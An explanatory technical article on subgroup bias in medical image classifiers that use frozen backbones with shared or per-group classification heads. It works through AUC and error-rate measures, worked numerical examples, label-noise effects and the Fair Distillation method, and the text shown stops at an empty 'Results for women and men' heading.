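# Subgroup Bias in Frozen Medical Image Backbones with Shared or Per-Group Classification Heads

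## The frozen backbone, the classification head and the measures of subgroup bias

A medical image classifier takes a radiograph, scan or photograph and returns a score for how likely the patient is to have a disease. Many current classifiers have two parts. A large neural network, the backbone, turns the image into a list of numbers called features, and a much smaller classifier, the head, turns those features into the score. Developers often take a ready-made backbone and freeze it, which means they leave it unchanged while they train the head. Subgroup bias is a difference in how well a classifier works for different groups of patients, such as women and men, or patients under and over 60.

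Subgroup bias matters because a hospital may use a classifier's score to sort its waiting list, and a sick patient whom the classifier calls healthy then waits longer for a doctor. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained whole networks on three public collections totaling 707,626 chest radiographs and measured how often the networks called patients with a finding healthy. In the collection from a Boston hospital, this happened more often to female patients, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. In a collection from a research hospital, men had the higher rate. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, instead tested frozen backbones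 with one head for all patients. Among patients under 40 at the same Boston hospital, their models detected a finding in a median of 50% of the radiographs that showed it for Hispanic or Latino patients, and 70% for White patients. This is one of the paper's starker comparisons, and across all ages no race difference in detection at that hospital reached statistical significance.

### One radiograph through the system

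Take a classifier for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. The radiograph is x. The backbone f computes the features z = f(x), and for RAD-DINO, a public chest X-ray backbone, z is a list of 768 numbers. The usual head h is a logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

h(z) = σ(w·z + b), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

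The system calls the radiograph positive if h(z) reaches a threshold t.

The backbone is much larger than the classification head. *Fair Distillation* (Masroor, Hassan and colleagues, 2024), which trains a backbone for fairness and then one head per group, used a backbone with about 11 million parameters and heads with about 500 each.

The backbone gets its 11 million numbers from pretraining, an earlier round of training on a large image collection. Pretraining often needs no disease labels. The network may learn to fill in hidden patches of an image or to match two altered copies of the same image. Other backbones learn by matching radiographs with their written reports, and some learn from labels. Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*, describe foundation models as backbones of this general kind, trained on very large collections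 so that others can adapt them to many tasks.

A shared head has one set of weights w and one constant b, which the developer fits to all training patients. For per-group heads, the developer fits a separate w and b to each group's training patients. The backbone stays the same, so a given radiograph has the same 768 features whichever head receives them. A per-group head can change only the weight on each feature and the constant added to the score.

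### Why developers freeze the backbone

The most obvious reason to freeze the backbone is cost. Queiroz and colleagues point out that few institutions and countries have the data, specialists and computing power for pretraining. Training a head needs very little. Kiraly, Baur and colleagues, who present Google's medical backbones in *Health AI Developer Foundations* (2024), trained classifiers on features from CT scans without graphics processors. They estimated that a dollar buys roughly 300,000 feature lists for pathology images if the service runs at capacity, or about a quarter as many from slower storage.

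Small datasets are another reason to freeze the backbone. A hospital with a few hundred labelled images can't sensibly adjust millions of weights, but it can fit a head. Kiraly and colleagues cite tuberculosis classifiers that were trained on the features of 45 radiographs and did no worse than radiologists on images from elsewhere.

Researchers sometimes have no choice but to keep a backbone frozen. When Google released this collection in November 2024, its CT and audio backbones were available only through an online interface that takes a file and returns features, so outside researchers could not retrain them. Kiraly and colleagues explain that the conditions attached to some training data rule out publishing the weights. Privacy rules, however, can make a local copy necessary, since Google's interfaces accept only de-identified data for research, and a hospital that may not send its images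 away needs the backbone on its own machines.

Freezing the backbone can reduce accuracy. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a review, notes that a new head cannot realign the features to a kind of image the backbone handles badly, and that good results on clean benchmarks may hide this problem. In *A computationally frugal open-source foundation model for thoracic disease detection* (2025), which covers lung CT, heads on frozen features were competitive, but retraining the whole network did better, especially for cancer.

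Some information never reaches the head. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, altered tiny areas of chest radiographs and trained classifiers to tell altered images from clean ones. The classifiers did barely better than chance on the summary vector that most pipelines use, but were almost perfect on features from just the altered area, taken from the same pass through the backbone. So the change was present in the backbone's features and was lost when the image was condensed into one vector.

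### Four public datasets

Most of the evidence on subgroup bias in these systems comes from a few datasets that record patients' age and sex. The two chest X-ray datasets also record race.

- CheXpert holds about 224,000 chest radiographs of some 65,000 patients at Stanford Hospital, taken between 2002 and 2017.
- MIMIC-CXR holds about 372,000 chest radiographs of some 65,000 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital mentioned above, taken between 2011 and 2016.
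- HAM10000 holds about 10,000 magnified photographs of pigmented skin lesions, which fairness studies usually sort into benign and malignant.
- PAPILA holds photographs of the retina from both eyes of each patient; leaving out doubtful cases gives 420 images, 87 of them with glaucoma.

Software extracted the disease labels in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR from radiologists' reports. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that such labels may carry the biases of the radiologists and the software. Every measure below treats the labels as correct.

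### Measures of ranking

The AUC (also written AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with a tie counting as half. It does not depend on a classification threshold. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

AUC_g is the AUC when both patients come from group g. The AUC gap is the highest AUC_g minus the lowest, and the worst-group AUC is the lowest. *MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark of fairness methods for medical imaging, emphasizes both because they reflect different ideas of fairness. The gap reflects the view that performance should be equal across groups, while the worst-group AUC reflects the view that a system should be judged by the group it serves worst.

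A developer can close a performance gap between groups by making the best-served group worse off, which helps nobody. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) therefore requires both a smaller gap and a loss in overall AUC of no more than 0.02. This limit protects small groups poorly because their losses barely change the overall AUC. A limit for every group would be stronger, but the audit leaves that to future work.

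The overall AUC also includes pairs made up of a sick man and a healthy woman, or the reverse, which no group AUC contains, so it is not an average of the group AUCs. One HAM10000 model of Masroor and colleagues had an overall AUC of 0.9300, higher than its AUC for either women (0.9276) or men (0.9287). With per-group heads, the overall AUC can fall if the two heads' scores are on different scales, even if each head ranks its own patients as well as before.

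### Error rates at the threshold

A working system has to classify each patient as positive or negative, so its results depend on the threshold. The false-negative rate is the share of patients with the disease whom the system classifies as negative, and sensitivity is the share of those patients whom it classifies as positive. The false-positive rate is the share of patients without the disease whom it classifies as positive.

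The underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with a finding whom the system labels healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues computed it as the false-positive rate for the label "no finding", where a positive means that the system labels the patient healthy. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does the same for "no finding" but uses the false-negative rate for each single disease. The two versions can give different results, since a patient whose pneumonia the system misses may still be flagged for effusion and so see a doctor.

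Papers also differ in how they calculate the gap between groups. Many subtract the lowest rate from the highest, whereas *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) compares each group with the largest group. Their rules for setting thresholds differ too. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues maximised the F1 score, which balances catching sick patients against avoiding false alarms; Yang and colleagues maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared); Lotfinia and colleagues aimed to catch 80% of positive images. These different thresholds alone make underdiagnosis rates hard to compare across papers.

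Groups with equal AUCs can have different error rates. Subtracting the same amount from every score in one group preserves the ranking within that group, so AUC_g does not change. But more of the group's sick patients now fall below the threshold, and fewer of its healthy patients rise above it. Lotfinia and colleagues found this pattern for race in 117 chest X-ray models, built from nine public backbones and 13 findings. Within each of the two hospitals that record race, none of the models had a significant race difference in AUC, but the false-positive rate differed significantly in 107 models in Boston and in 54 at Stanford. For age, by contrast, 64 of the 117 models had significant within-hospital differences in AUC as well.

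### Equity-scaled AUC

Some authors want one number for accuracy and fairness together. The equity-scaled AUC, or ES-AUC, takes the overall AUC and reduces it according to how far the groups' AUCs depart from it. There is no single formula. Masroor and colleagues divide by one plus the mean departure:

ES-AUC = AUC / (1 + (1/A) · Σ |AUC − AUC_g|)

Here A should be the number of groups, because only division by two reproduces their published figures for the two sexes. Their supplement numbers the groups from 0 to A, which, taken literally, would make A equal to 1 for two sexes and turn the mean into a sum. *FairEnc* (2026), on glaucoma detection, uses the plain sum, so its penalty tends to grow with the number of groups. *FairMedFM* (2024), a benchmark of medical foundation models, uses the standard deviation of the group AUCs.

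The choice of measure can change which of two models appears less biased. Masroor and colleagues report results on PAPILA for two conventionally trained models, one of them trained with CutMix, a technique that pastes pieces of training images into one another. The last column below shows the sum for the same figures.

| Model | Overall AUC | Women | Men | AUC gap | ES-AUC, mean | ES-AUC, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
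| Without CutMix | 0.8433 | 0.8447 | 0.8267 | 0.0180 | 0.8358 | 0.8284 |
| With CutMix | 0.9142 | 0.9714 | 0.8214 | 0.1500 | 0.8504 | 0.7950 |

CutMix raised the AUC for women a great deal and lowered it slightly for men. The model trained with CutMix scores better under the mean formula, even though its gap between women and men is eight times as wide, and clearly worse under the sum formula. The PAPILA test set has only about 84 images, so these figures illustrate how the formulas differ but are weak evidence about CutMix. An ES-AUC is nearly useless unless it is reported with its formula and the group AUCs.

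### Three questions inside "bias in the representation"

Researchers often call the features a representation, and "bias in the representation" can mean at least three things. To distinguish them, suppose the backbone returns only two features, z1 and z2. Among patients of the same sex and disease status, each feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Disease is equally common in both sexes.

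Features can contain enough information to predict a patient's group even if the diagnosis does not rely on it. Suppose women average 3 points higher than men on z1, and disease raises z2 by 2 points in everyone. A small classifier could then tell the sexes apart almost perfectly, but a disease head that uses only z2 would still have an AUC of 0.92 for both. Yang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the frozen features of CheXzero, a chest X-ray foundation model, and identified female patients with an AUC of 0.92 and Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. In the example, if the sexes differed on z2 instead of z1, all of one sex's scores would shift, and a shared threshold would produce unequal error rates at equal AUC. This would resemble the race result of Lotfinia and colleagues, though their tests do not identify its cause.

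Disease can be harder to detect in one group than in another. If disease raises z2 by 2 points in men but only 1 point in women, and z1 carries no information about disease, the best possible AUC is 0.92 for men and 0.76 for women. The women's AUC is lower because sick and healthy women overlap more in the features themselves. The loss of small lesions that Muthyala and colleagues measured could have this effect on any group whose disease tends to appear as small lesions.

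A shared head can perform worse than per-group heads when disease affects different features in different groups. Suppose disease raises z2 by 2 points in men and z1 by 2 points in women, and healthy men and women have the same feature distribution. A linear head trained on one sex can reach an AUC of 0.92 for that sex. A shared linear head trained on equal numbers of men and women has to weight the two features equally, and it reaches 0.84 for both. The AUC gap is zero, but both sexes get a worse classifier than the features allow. If the training data include more men than women, the head gives more weight to z2, and the AUC for women falls below that for men. One can't tell from the shared head's AUCs alone whether this has happened or the disease is harder to detect in women.

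## What a separate head can and cannot correct when the features are fixed

If a shared head ranks one group's patients badly, fitting a new head to that group alone, on the same frozen features, sometimes raises the group's AUC a good deal and sometimes barely changes it. A small numerical example can show why. A separate head helps if disease affects different features in the two groups, or if one group's scores are shifted. It can't help a group whose features carry only a weak signal of the disease, and it can do harm if that group's training labels are wrong.

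The example has two groups, A and B, and half the patients in each are sick. Among sick patients, and likewise among healthy ones, every feature follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the features are uncorrelated. Disease moves the average patient by a distance d in some direction. A linear head that scores patients along that direction gives healthy patients an average of 0 and sick patients an average of d. Now draw one sick and one healthy patient. The difference between their scores averages d, and its variance is 2, since the two variances add. The sick patient therefore has the higher score with probability

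AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(u) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below u. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, give the same formula for any linear head, with d replaced by the head's signal-to-noise ratio. That is the distance between its average scores for sick and healthy patients, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within each class. Their data were features of language models, but the formula only needs the scores in each class to follow a bell curve.

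### When the disease signal is weaker in one group

Suppose disease shifts patients' features in the same direction in both groups, but d is 2 in A and 1 in B. The best linear head then has an AUC of 0.921 for A and 0.760 for B. Fitting a separate head to B's patients doesn't raise B's AUC, because the shared head already scores them along the right direction. Replacing the linear head with a neural network doesn't help either. The probability of disease rises steadily along that direction, so the linear score already ranks B's patients by true risk, and no other ranking has a higher AUC.

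Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, write this ceiling down for data of any shape. Let η be the probability that a patient with given features is sick, and θ the share of all patients who are sick. The best AUC that any scoring function can reach is

AUC* = 1 − E[min{η(1 − η′), η′(1 − η)}] / (2θ(1 − θ))

where η and η′ belong to two patients drawn at random and E is the average over such pairs. No head appears in the formula. The ceiling depends only on the patients and the features, and it is low when the features leave many diagnoses uncertain.

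In the example, the best linear head reaches this ceiling because disease shifts the features without changing their spread. Real features may not behave this way. If a disease left a feature's average at 0 but tripled its standard deviation, a linear head would have an AUC of 0.5, while a head that scored patients by their distance from 0 would reach 0.795. So a low AUC from a linear head doesn't prove that the features lack the information, and a small nonlinear head is worth trying before concluding that the backbone lost it.

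No head can pass the ceiling because a head gets only the features and nothing else about the image. If a sick woman and a healthy woman have the same 768 features, every head gives them the same score, however different their radiographs were. The general version of this in information theory is the data processing inequality, by which processing a signal can't add information about its source. A per-group head also uses the patient's group, but that is the same for everyone in B, so it can't help to rank one B patient above another.

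Muthyala and colleagues found this kind of loss for real lesions, comparing small lesions with large ones rather than groups of patients. They used 3,543 chest radiographs on which radiologists had drawn boxes around abnormalities. With a linear head on RAD-DINO's summary vector, the AUC was 0.854 for larger nodules and 0.611 for smaller ones. They then averaged each backbone's local features over only the boxed area, and trained heads to tell a lesion from a same-sized area of a radiograph without that kind of lesion. Across five backbones and three kinds of lesion, every AUC was at least 0.899, and the overall disadvantage of small lesions disappeared.

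The ceiling therefore depends on the feature vector passed to the head, and a developer may be able to raise it without retraining the backbone. However, averaging the local features over the whole image did not produce the same recovery, and a deployed system has no radiologist to draw the box, so it would need another way to find the suspicious area first.

A group's signal can also be weak for reasons unrelated to the backbone. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example of a group whose disease doctors systematically diagnose later, so that the same condition looks more severe on the radiograph. The group with earlier diagnoses would then have the smaller d. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) calls such differences presentation disparities and argues that a performance gap on its own is a poor measure of algorithmic bias, because a disease is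 not guaranteed to be equally predictable in all groups. Where the disparity is unfair, the paper says it is unclear whether anything other than better data can remedy it in general.

Working outside imaging, Fong, Kumar and colleagues (2021) similarly argue in *Fairness for AUC via Feature Augmentation* that if the features predict well for the majority but are uninformative for the minority, no algorithm can improve the minority's predictions until new features are collected. Their procedure adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one that most raises the AUC of the currently worse-off group. On reoffending and hospital readmission data, it made the groups about as equal as a procedure that minimised the gap directly, with much higher AUCs. In an imaging system, the new features might come from a second backbone or from the patient's record.

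Some developers train a backbone so that its features don't reveal the patient's group, which can also lower the best performance any head can reach. Jones and Glocker (2025) show in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that if future patients resemble the training patients, removing group information that ordinary training would have kept harms the diagnosis. They argue that ordinary training, in the ideal case, keeps group information only where it helps predict the label. Removing it can help if the association is spurious and will be gone when the system is in use. If the association is real, no head can recover the lost information once the backbone is frozen.

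### When disease affects different features in each group

Now let d be 2 in both groups, but let the two disease directions lie 60 degrees apart, and let healthy patients have the same distribution in both groups. A shared linear head trained on equal numbers of A and B patients points midway between the disease directions, 30 degrees from each. Its signal-to-noise ratio is 2·cos 30°, or 1.73, and its AUC is 0.890 for both groups. Each group's own head reaches 0.921, so the shared head again lowers AUC for both groups even though the gap between them is zero.

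With four A patients for every B patient, a linear head fitted with Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard method, is about 15 degrees from A's direction and 45 degrees from B's, which gives AUCs of roughly 0.91 for A and 0.84 for B. A head trained on A alone is 60 degrees from B's direction and gives B an AUC of 0.760.

With the shared head, B scores 0.760 whether its signal is weak or the head points the wrong way for B. Refitting the head on B's patients separates the two cases, because B stays at 0.760 if the signal is weak and rises to 0.921 if the direction was wrong. However, a head with 768 weights fitted to a few hundred B patients may overfit enough to do worse than the shared head, even though the ideal direction for B is better than the shared one. A refit that fails to help is therefore weak evidence about the features unless B is large.

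The angle between the two groups' weight vectors could replace the refit's AUC in the example, because the features there are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Real features don't meet these conditions, so two weight vectors can differ a lot in directions in which the data hardly vary, with little effect on the scores. Ying and colleagues compared many pairs of linear heads trained on different datasets. The ordinary cosine between weight vectors sometimes explained only 6% of the variation in how well one dataset's head worked on another dataset, while a cosine weighted by the covariance of the data explained at least 93% in every setting.

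### When one group's scores are shifted

Suppose instead that the two groups share a direction and a d of 2, but B's scores are all 0.5 lower, so healthy B patients average −0.5 and sick ones 1.5. The AUC is still 0.921 for both groups. At a threshold of 1, however, the false-positive rate is 0.159 for A and 0.067 for B, and sensitivity is 0.841 for A and 0.691 for B, so the system misses nearly twice as large a share of sick patients in B as in A.

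This shift is the easiest problem to correct. A threshold of 0.5 for B gives it the same sensitivity and false-positive rate as A, and a per-group head does the same by adding 0.5 to its constant. The correction also raises the overall AUC from 0.915 to 0.921, because the shift had given some sick B patients lower scores than healthy A patients.

Separate heads can also create unequal error rates where the shared head's were equal. A logistic head estimates the probability of disease, which depends on how common the disease is in the training data. If the shift is removed and half of A's patients are sick but only a fifth of B's, B's own head has a lower constant. A probability cutoff of 0.5 then corresponds to a score of 1.69 for B and 1 for A, and sensitivity is 0.62 for B and 0.84 for A. Both heads' probabilities are correct, so a developer who wants equal sensitivity has to set the cutoffs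 to achieve it.

### How a shared head can imitate separate ones

A shared head may treat the groups differently even though nobody tells it who belongs to which. Jones and Glocker explain this with the law of total probability, which they write for images and which holds equally for features:

p(y | z) = Σ_a p(y | z, a) · p(a | z)

Here y is the disease label, z the features and a the group. The first factor is the prediction that a head for group a would make, and the second is the probability that the patient belongs to that group. If the features identify the group, the second factor is close to 1 for the patient's group and close to 0 for the others, so the sum reduces to the prediction of that group's head. A sufficiently flexible head fitted to all patients then makes the same predictions as separate heads would.

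The usual linear head can make only a partial correction. Suppose the example also has a feature that carries no information about disease but averages 3 points higher in B than in A, which separates the groups with an AUC of 0.983. Giving this feature a weight of one sixth raises B's average score by 0.5, which cancels the shift but adds a little noise, lowering the AUC from 0.921 to 0.918. Fisher's discriminant, trained on equal numbers from both groups, would give the feature a smaller weight and cancel about 70% of the shift.

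However, a shared linear head can't correct for different disease directions. Its weight on the group feature shifts the score but can't change the weights on the other features, which is what B would need. A more flexible head could check which side of the midpoint the group feature falls on and apply A's weights or B's accordingly. About 7% of patients fall on the wrong side and get the wrong weights, but both groups still have an AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.890 for the shared linear head and 0.921 for separate heads. A small neural network can learn this rule, but a logistic regression can't unless the developer also gives it products of the features as inputs.

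Per-group heads can improve most on a shared head when the shared head is linear or when the features contain little information about the group.

### When one group's labels are wrong

In the last version of the example, the groups don't differ in their features at all, and d is 2 for both. But the people or software that labelled the data missed 30% of B's sick patients, at random, and recorded them as healthy. A B patient's probability of having a "sick" label is now 0.7 times the true probability of disease, and a head that fits the labels well learns this reduced probability. With a cutoff of 0.5, it flags a patient only if the true risk is above 0.5/0.7, or 0.714. B's sensitivity falls from 0.841 to 0.706. (A logistic head can only approximate this, since its output can approach 1 and the reduced probability never exceeds 0.7.)

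Statisticians call this problem learning from positive and unlabelled data, because a "sick" label is reliable but a "healthy" label may mean only that nobody found the disease. In their survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2018) explain that when the misses are random, the reduced probabilities still rank patients correctly, and dividing them by the share of sick patients with a correct label recovers the true probabilities. For B, that means dividing by 0.7 or, equivalently, lowering the cutoff to 0.35. This correction requires knowing the 0.7, which equals the share of patients labelled sick divided by the share who really are sick. A careful second reading of a random sample of B's images could provide an estimate of the true share.

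Without such a reading, the problem is easy to misdiagnose. B's true AUC is still 0.921, but if the test labels have the same errors as the training labels, 23% of the patients recorded as healthy are sick. The classifier has only a 50% chance of ranking a correctly labeled sick patient above one of these, so the measured AUC falls to 0.824. The general formula of Ushio and colleagues for the effect of label noise gives the same figure in the limit where every replacement label is "healthy". The lower AUC makes B look like a group with a weak disease signal, so a developer might look for a better backbone even though the problem is in the labels.

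Missed diagnoses also do the least harm when they are random. Doctors are more likely to miss faint disease than obvious disease. Bekker and Davis show that patients keep the same ranking if the chance of a correct label rises steadily with the true probability of disease, but a single number can no longer correct the probabilities. If the misses depend on something else, the ranking can change too. For example, poorer patients may be diagnosed less often because they see a doctor less often. If the features reflect this, a head can learn to give lower scores to the kind of patient whose disease goes unrecorded, and changing the threshold won't fix that.

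### Subgroup separability and who bears the label errors

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, asked which patients are harmed by such errors when a single network serves everyone. They start from the same sum over groups as above and use "subgroup separability" to mean how easily a classifier can tell the groups apart. If the groups are easy to separate, the network learns B's faulty labels for B and A's correct labels for A, so only B's sensitivity falls. If the groups are indistinguishable, the network has to fit one average rule to both. The faulty labels then affect B less but also harm A, and comparing the groups does not reveal that the network has become worse for everybody.

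In the example, with a cutoff of 0.5 and heads that fit their labels exactly, the sensitivities work out as follows.

| Heads | B's share of training patients | Learned probability for B, relative to the truth | Sensitivity for A | Sensitivity for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-group | any | 0.70 | 0.841 | 0.706 |
| Shared, groups indistinguishable | one half | 0.85 | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Shared, groups indistinguishable | one tenth | 0.97 | 0.834 | 0.834 |

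A small group gains a lot from sharing a head, because the correct labels of the larger group nearly drown out its errors.

Jones and colleagues first measured separability by training whole networks to predict the group for eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. The images came from the four datasets described earlier and Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of skin photographs. The AUC ranged from 0.642 for sex in PAPILA's retinal photographs to 0.986 for sex in MIMIC-CXR. It was above 0.9 for all six chest X-ray combinations and below 0.9 for all five skin and eye combinations.

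Jones and colleagues then relabelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy. For each combination, they trained ten networks on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, and tested them all on original labels. Where separability was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly in either group. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as separability rose, while the other group mostly held steady, except for sex in MIMIC-CXR, where the correctly labelled group also lost a significant amount. They suspect that the network had learned two separate rules, each from only part of the data. If so, per-group heads have the same drawback, since each is designed to learn from only one group's data.

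The results fit the theory, but they don't isolate separability very well. Between 58% and 94% of each group's images carry a disease label in the chest X-ray data, compared with between 6% and 30% in the skin and eye data. Missing sick patients lowers accuracy far more where most patients are sick, so part of the trend may come from differences in how common disease is across the datasets.

In a later experiment that kept the dataset and task the same, *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise dense breast tissue on about 192,000 mammograms. They grouped the images either by the three scanner makers, which a network could tell apart perfectly, or into three random thirds, which no network could tell apart. In one group at a time, they changed the label to "not dense" for 30% of the patients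 in the second-densest of four categories.

When the label errors were in the Fujifilm images, which made up 2.7% of the total, sensitivity fell from 0.923 to 0.750 for Fujifilm and changed by less than 0.01 for the other makers. No group's sensitivity changed by more than 0.006 when the errors were in a random third of the images, although that third was about twelve times the size of the Fujifilm group. These figures use a threshold set on correct labels. Scanner makers are not patient groups, and both this study and the 2023 one trained whole networks, but the difference between the two results is hard to explain without separability.

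Stanley and colleagues also repeated the test with thresholds set on labels that contained the errors, which matters for anyone who plans to correct a shifted group with its own threshold. They chose the threshold to give a false-positive rate of 10%. When the errors were in the images from Hologic, which made up 89% of the data, sensitivity for Hologic was 0.898 with a threshold set on correct labels and 0.518 with one set on faulty labels. Dense images with a wrong label counted as false positives, so the threshold had to rise to keep the rate at 10%. Similarly, in the example, if B's threshold is set for 10% false positives, its sensitivity is 0.76 with correct labels and 0.39 when 30% of the sick patients are recorded as healthy.

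When Jones and colleagues froze their trained networks and refitted the last layer to predict the group, they found that networks trained on faulty labels had picked up more group information where the images contained more of it. Networks trained on the original labels showed no significant trend of this kind. This part of their 2023 account changes with a frozen foundation model, whose features can reveal the group before any disease label is involved, as Yang and colleagues found for sex in CheXzero. The bias of a shared head on such a backbone depends on how well the head can tell the groups apart using the features, which may be less well than a whole network can using the images.

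Separability in this sense no longer matters with per-group heads, because the developer sorts patients by their recorded group, which amounts to setting p(a | z) to 1 for that group regardless of the features. Each head then learns its own group's labels, including the errors, with no correct labels from other patients to dilute them. For example, a network can barely tell men from women in PAPILA's retinal photographs. If doctors had missed glaucoma more often in women, a shared head would spread the effect over both sexes, while a head trained only on the women would reproduce it in full.

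## Training a backbone for overall fairness and then one head per group

Fair Distillation, or FairDi, trains a backbone to perform evenly across patient groups, freezes it, and fits a separate head to each group's patients. A single shared head then learns to imitate the group heads, so the finished system doesn't need to know which group a patient belongs to. Masroor and colleagues tested each of these heads on women and on men, so their results can be used to check whether separate heads help on real images. On HAM10000's skin photographs, separate heads appear to raise the AUC for each sex by 0.02 to 0.03, but it is much less clear that the gain has anything to do with sex.

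FairDi appeared in 2024 and seems to have stayed a preprint. *Fairness Beyond Demographics* (Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, still cites it as one.

### An earlier design with one head per domain

Networks with a shared backbone and separate heads are older than FairDi. Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, trained a network to sort small photographs into ten kinds of object. They made half of the training photographs grey, so that 95% of the photographs were in colour for five kinds of object and 95% were grey for the other five. The network could therefore use colour as a shortcut. On test photographs without this imbalance, an ordinary classifier was right 88.5% of the time.

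Wang and colleagues then gave the network one head for colour photographs and another for grey ones. Using the head that matched each photograph raised accuracy only to 88.9%, but adding the two heads' scores raised it to 92.0%.

A likely reason is that each head had learned the imbalance in its own data. The colour head was trained on 4,750 photographs of each common kind of object and 250 of each rare kind, so it favoured the common ones. The grey head had the opposite bias, and adding the scores cancelled much of both. Patient groups rarely have opposite imbalances like these, so a hospital shouldn't expect the same benefit from adding scores. The weak result of the matching heads is more useful as a warning, because a head trained on one group learns whatever is peculiar to that group's data. Wang and colleagues also trained the backbone together with its heads, whereas FairDi finishes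 training the backbone before it trains the heads.

### Step 0: the Fair Identity Scaling loss

Step 0 trains a backbone and one shared head on all patients. The backbone is ResNet18, a fairly small network that produces 512 features. The loss, Fair Identity Scaling, comes from Luo and colleagues (2023), in *FairVision*, who developed it for eye disease screening. It multiplies each patient's ordinary classification loss ℓ by a weight:

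w = (1 − c)·s_I + c·s_G

The individual term s_I gives more weight to patients whom the network currently gets wrong:

s_I = e^ℓ / Σ e^ℓ

The sum runs over the batch, the small set of images that the network processes before each update. With the usual cross-entropy loss, e^ℓ equals 1/p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the patient's recorded label. A patient with p = 0.1 therefore counts nine times as much as one with p = 0.9. Unfortunately, a healthy patient wrongly labeled "sick" also has a low p, so the term gives extra weight to label errors as well as difficult cases.

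The group term s_G gives more weight to groups whose losses look unlike those of the whole batch:

s_G = e^(o_a) / Σ_g e^(o_g)

Here a is the patient's group, and o_a is the optimal transport distance between that group's losses and all patients' losses. In its simplest form, this distance is the smallest average amount by which the losses in one set must move to match those in the other. Masroor and colleagues set c = 0.5 in Step 0 to balance accuracy against fairness.

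With two groups and the simple distance, the group term gives more weight to patients in the smaller group, even if the network serves that group better. The overall loss distribution is a mixture of the two groups' distributions, so if those are a distance D apart, each group's o equals D times the other group's share of the batch. For example, if D is 0.5 and the groups make up 80% and 20% of the batch, their distances from the overall distribution are 0.1 and 0.4, and a patient in the smaller group gets 1.35 times the group weight of a patient in the larger one. Groups of equal size get the same weight however much their losses differ. Women make up 46% of HAM10000, so on average this term should hardly favour either sex. Other forms of optimal transport distance need not follow this rule exactly.

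The two terms also differ in scale. s_I sums to 1 over all images in the batch, while s_G sums to 1 over the groups, so in a batch of 64 with two groups, s_I averages 0.016 and s_G averages about 0.5. Suppose one patient has p = 0.05 and the other 63 have p = 0.8. The first patient counts 16 times as much as each of the others when c = 0, but only about 1.4 times as much when c = 0.5. Training with the Step 0 loss on two groups of similar size is therefore close to ordinary training, unless the software rescales the terms.

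Even so, the AUC on HAM10000 rose from 0.8785 to 0.9276 for women and from 0.9157 to 0.9287 for men when Fair Identity Scaling replaced the ordinary loss, with CutMix used in both cases. The group term is unlikely to explain this improvement. The emphasis on difficult patients may have helped, or the two training runs may have differed by chance.

### Step 1: a head for each group

Step 1 freezes the backbone and trains a new, randomly initialized linear head for each group on that group's patients. The loss is the same except that c is set to 0, which leaves only the emphasis on difficult patients.

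Training stops when the AUC on the group's own validation patients has not improved for five passes through the data. The developers set these patients aside for such choices. In PAPILA, 10% of the images are for validation, so the decision about when to stop training the men's head rested on about 15 images of men's eyes, three or four of them with glaucoma.

*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) reuses Steps 0 and 1 in PecMan, a system that divides cases between group heads and doctors.

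### Step 2: distilling the group heads into one

Distillation trains one model to reproduce the predictions of another. In Step 2, a new shared linear head, again with random starting weights, learns from all patients on the same frozen features. For a woman's image it imitates the women's head, and for a man's image the men's head. For each patient, the loss is

λ·τ²·KL + (1 − λ)·w·ℓ

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the shared head's prediction is from the group head's. The second part is the Fair Identity Scaling loss on the recorded label, again with c = 0.5. Masroor and colleagues set λ to 0.95 and the temperature τ to 1.5.

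With these values, the factor on KL is 0.95 × 1.5², or about 2.14, while the factor on the label loss is 0.05·w, where w is at most 1. The shared head therefore learns the diagnosis almost entirely from the group heads. If a group head has learned its group's label errors, the shared head learns them too.

The temperature softens the group heads' predictions by dividing their log-odds by 1.5, which turns a probability of 0.90 into 0.81. Distillation usually softens both models' predictions during training, but FairDi's published formula softens only the group heads' predictions, so the shared head learns the softened values themselves. This doesn't change how the shared head ranks patients, but its probabilities will tend to be too close to one half, and a hospital would have to recalibrate them before using them as probabilities.

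The distilled system uses group membership only during training. At inference, it is one backbone with one linear head and takes 0.033 seconds per image, the same as an ordinary network. Training on HAM10000 took about 40 minutes on one graphics card, counting the two group heads as training in parallel. Step 0 alone took about 18 minutes.

### Results for women and men

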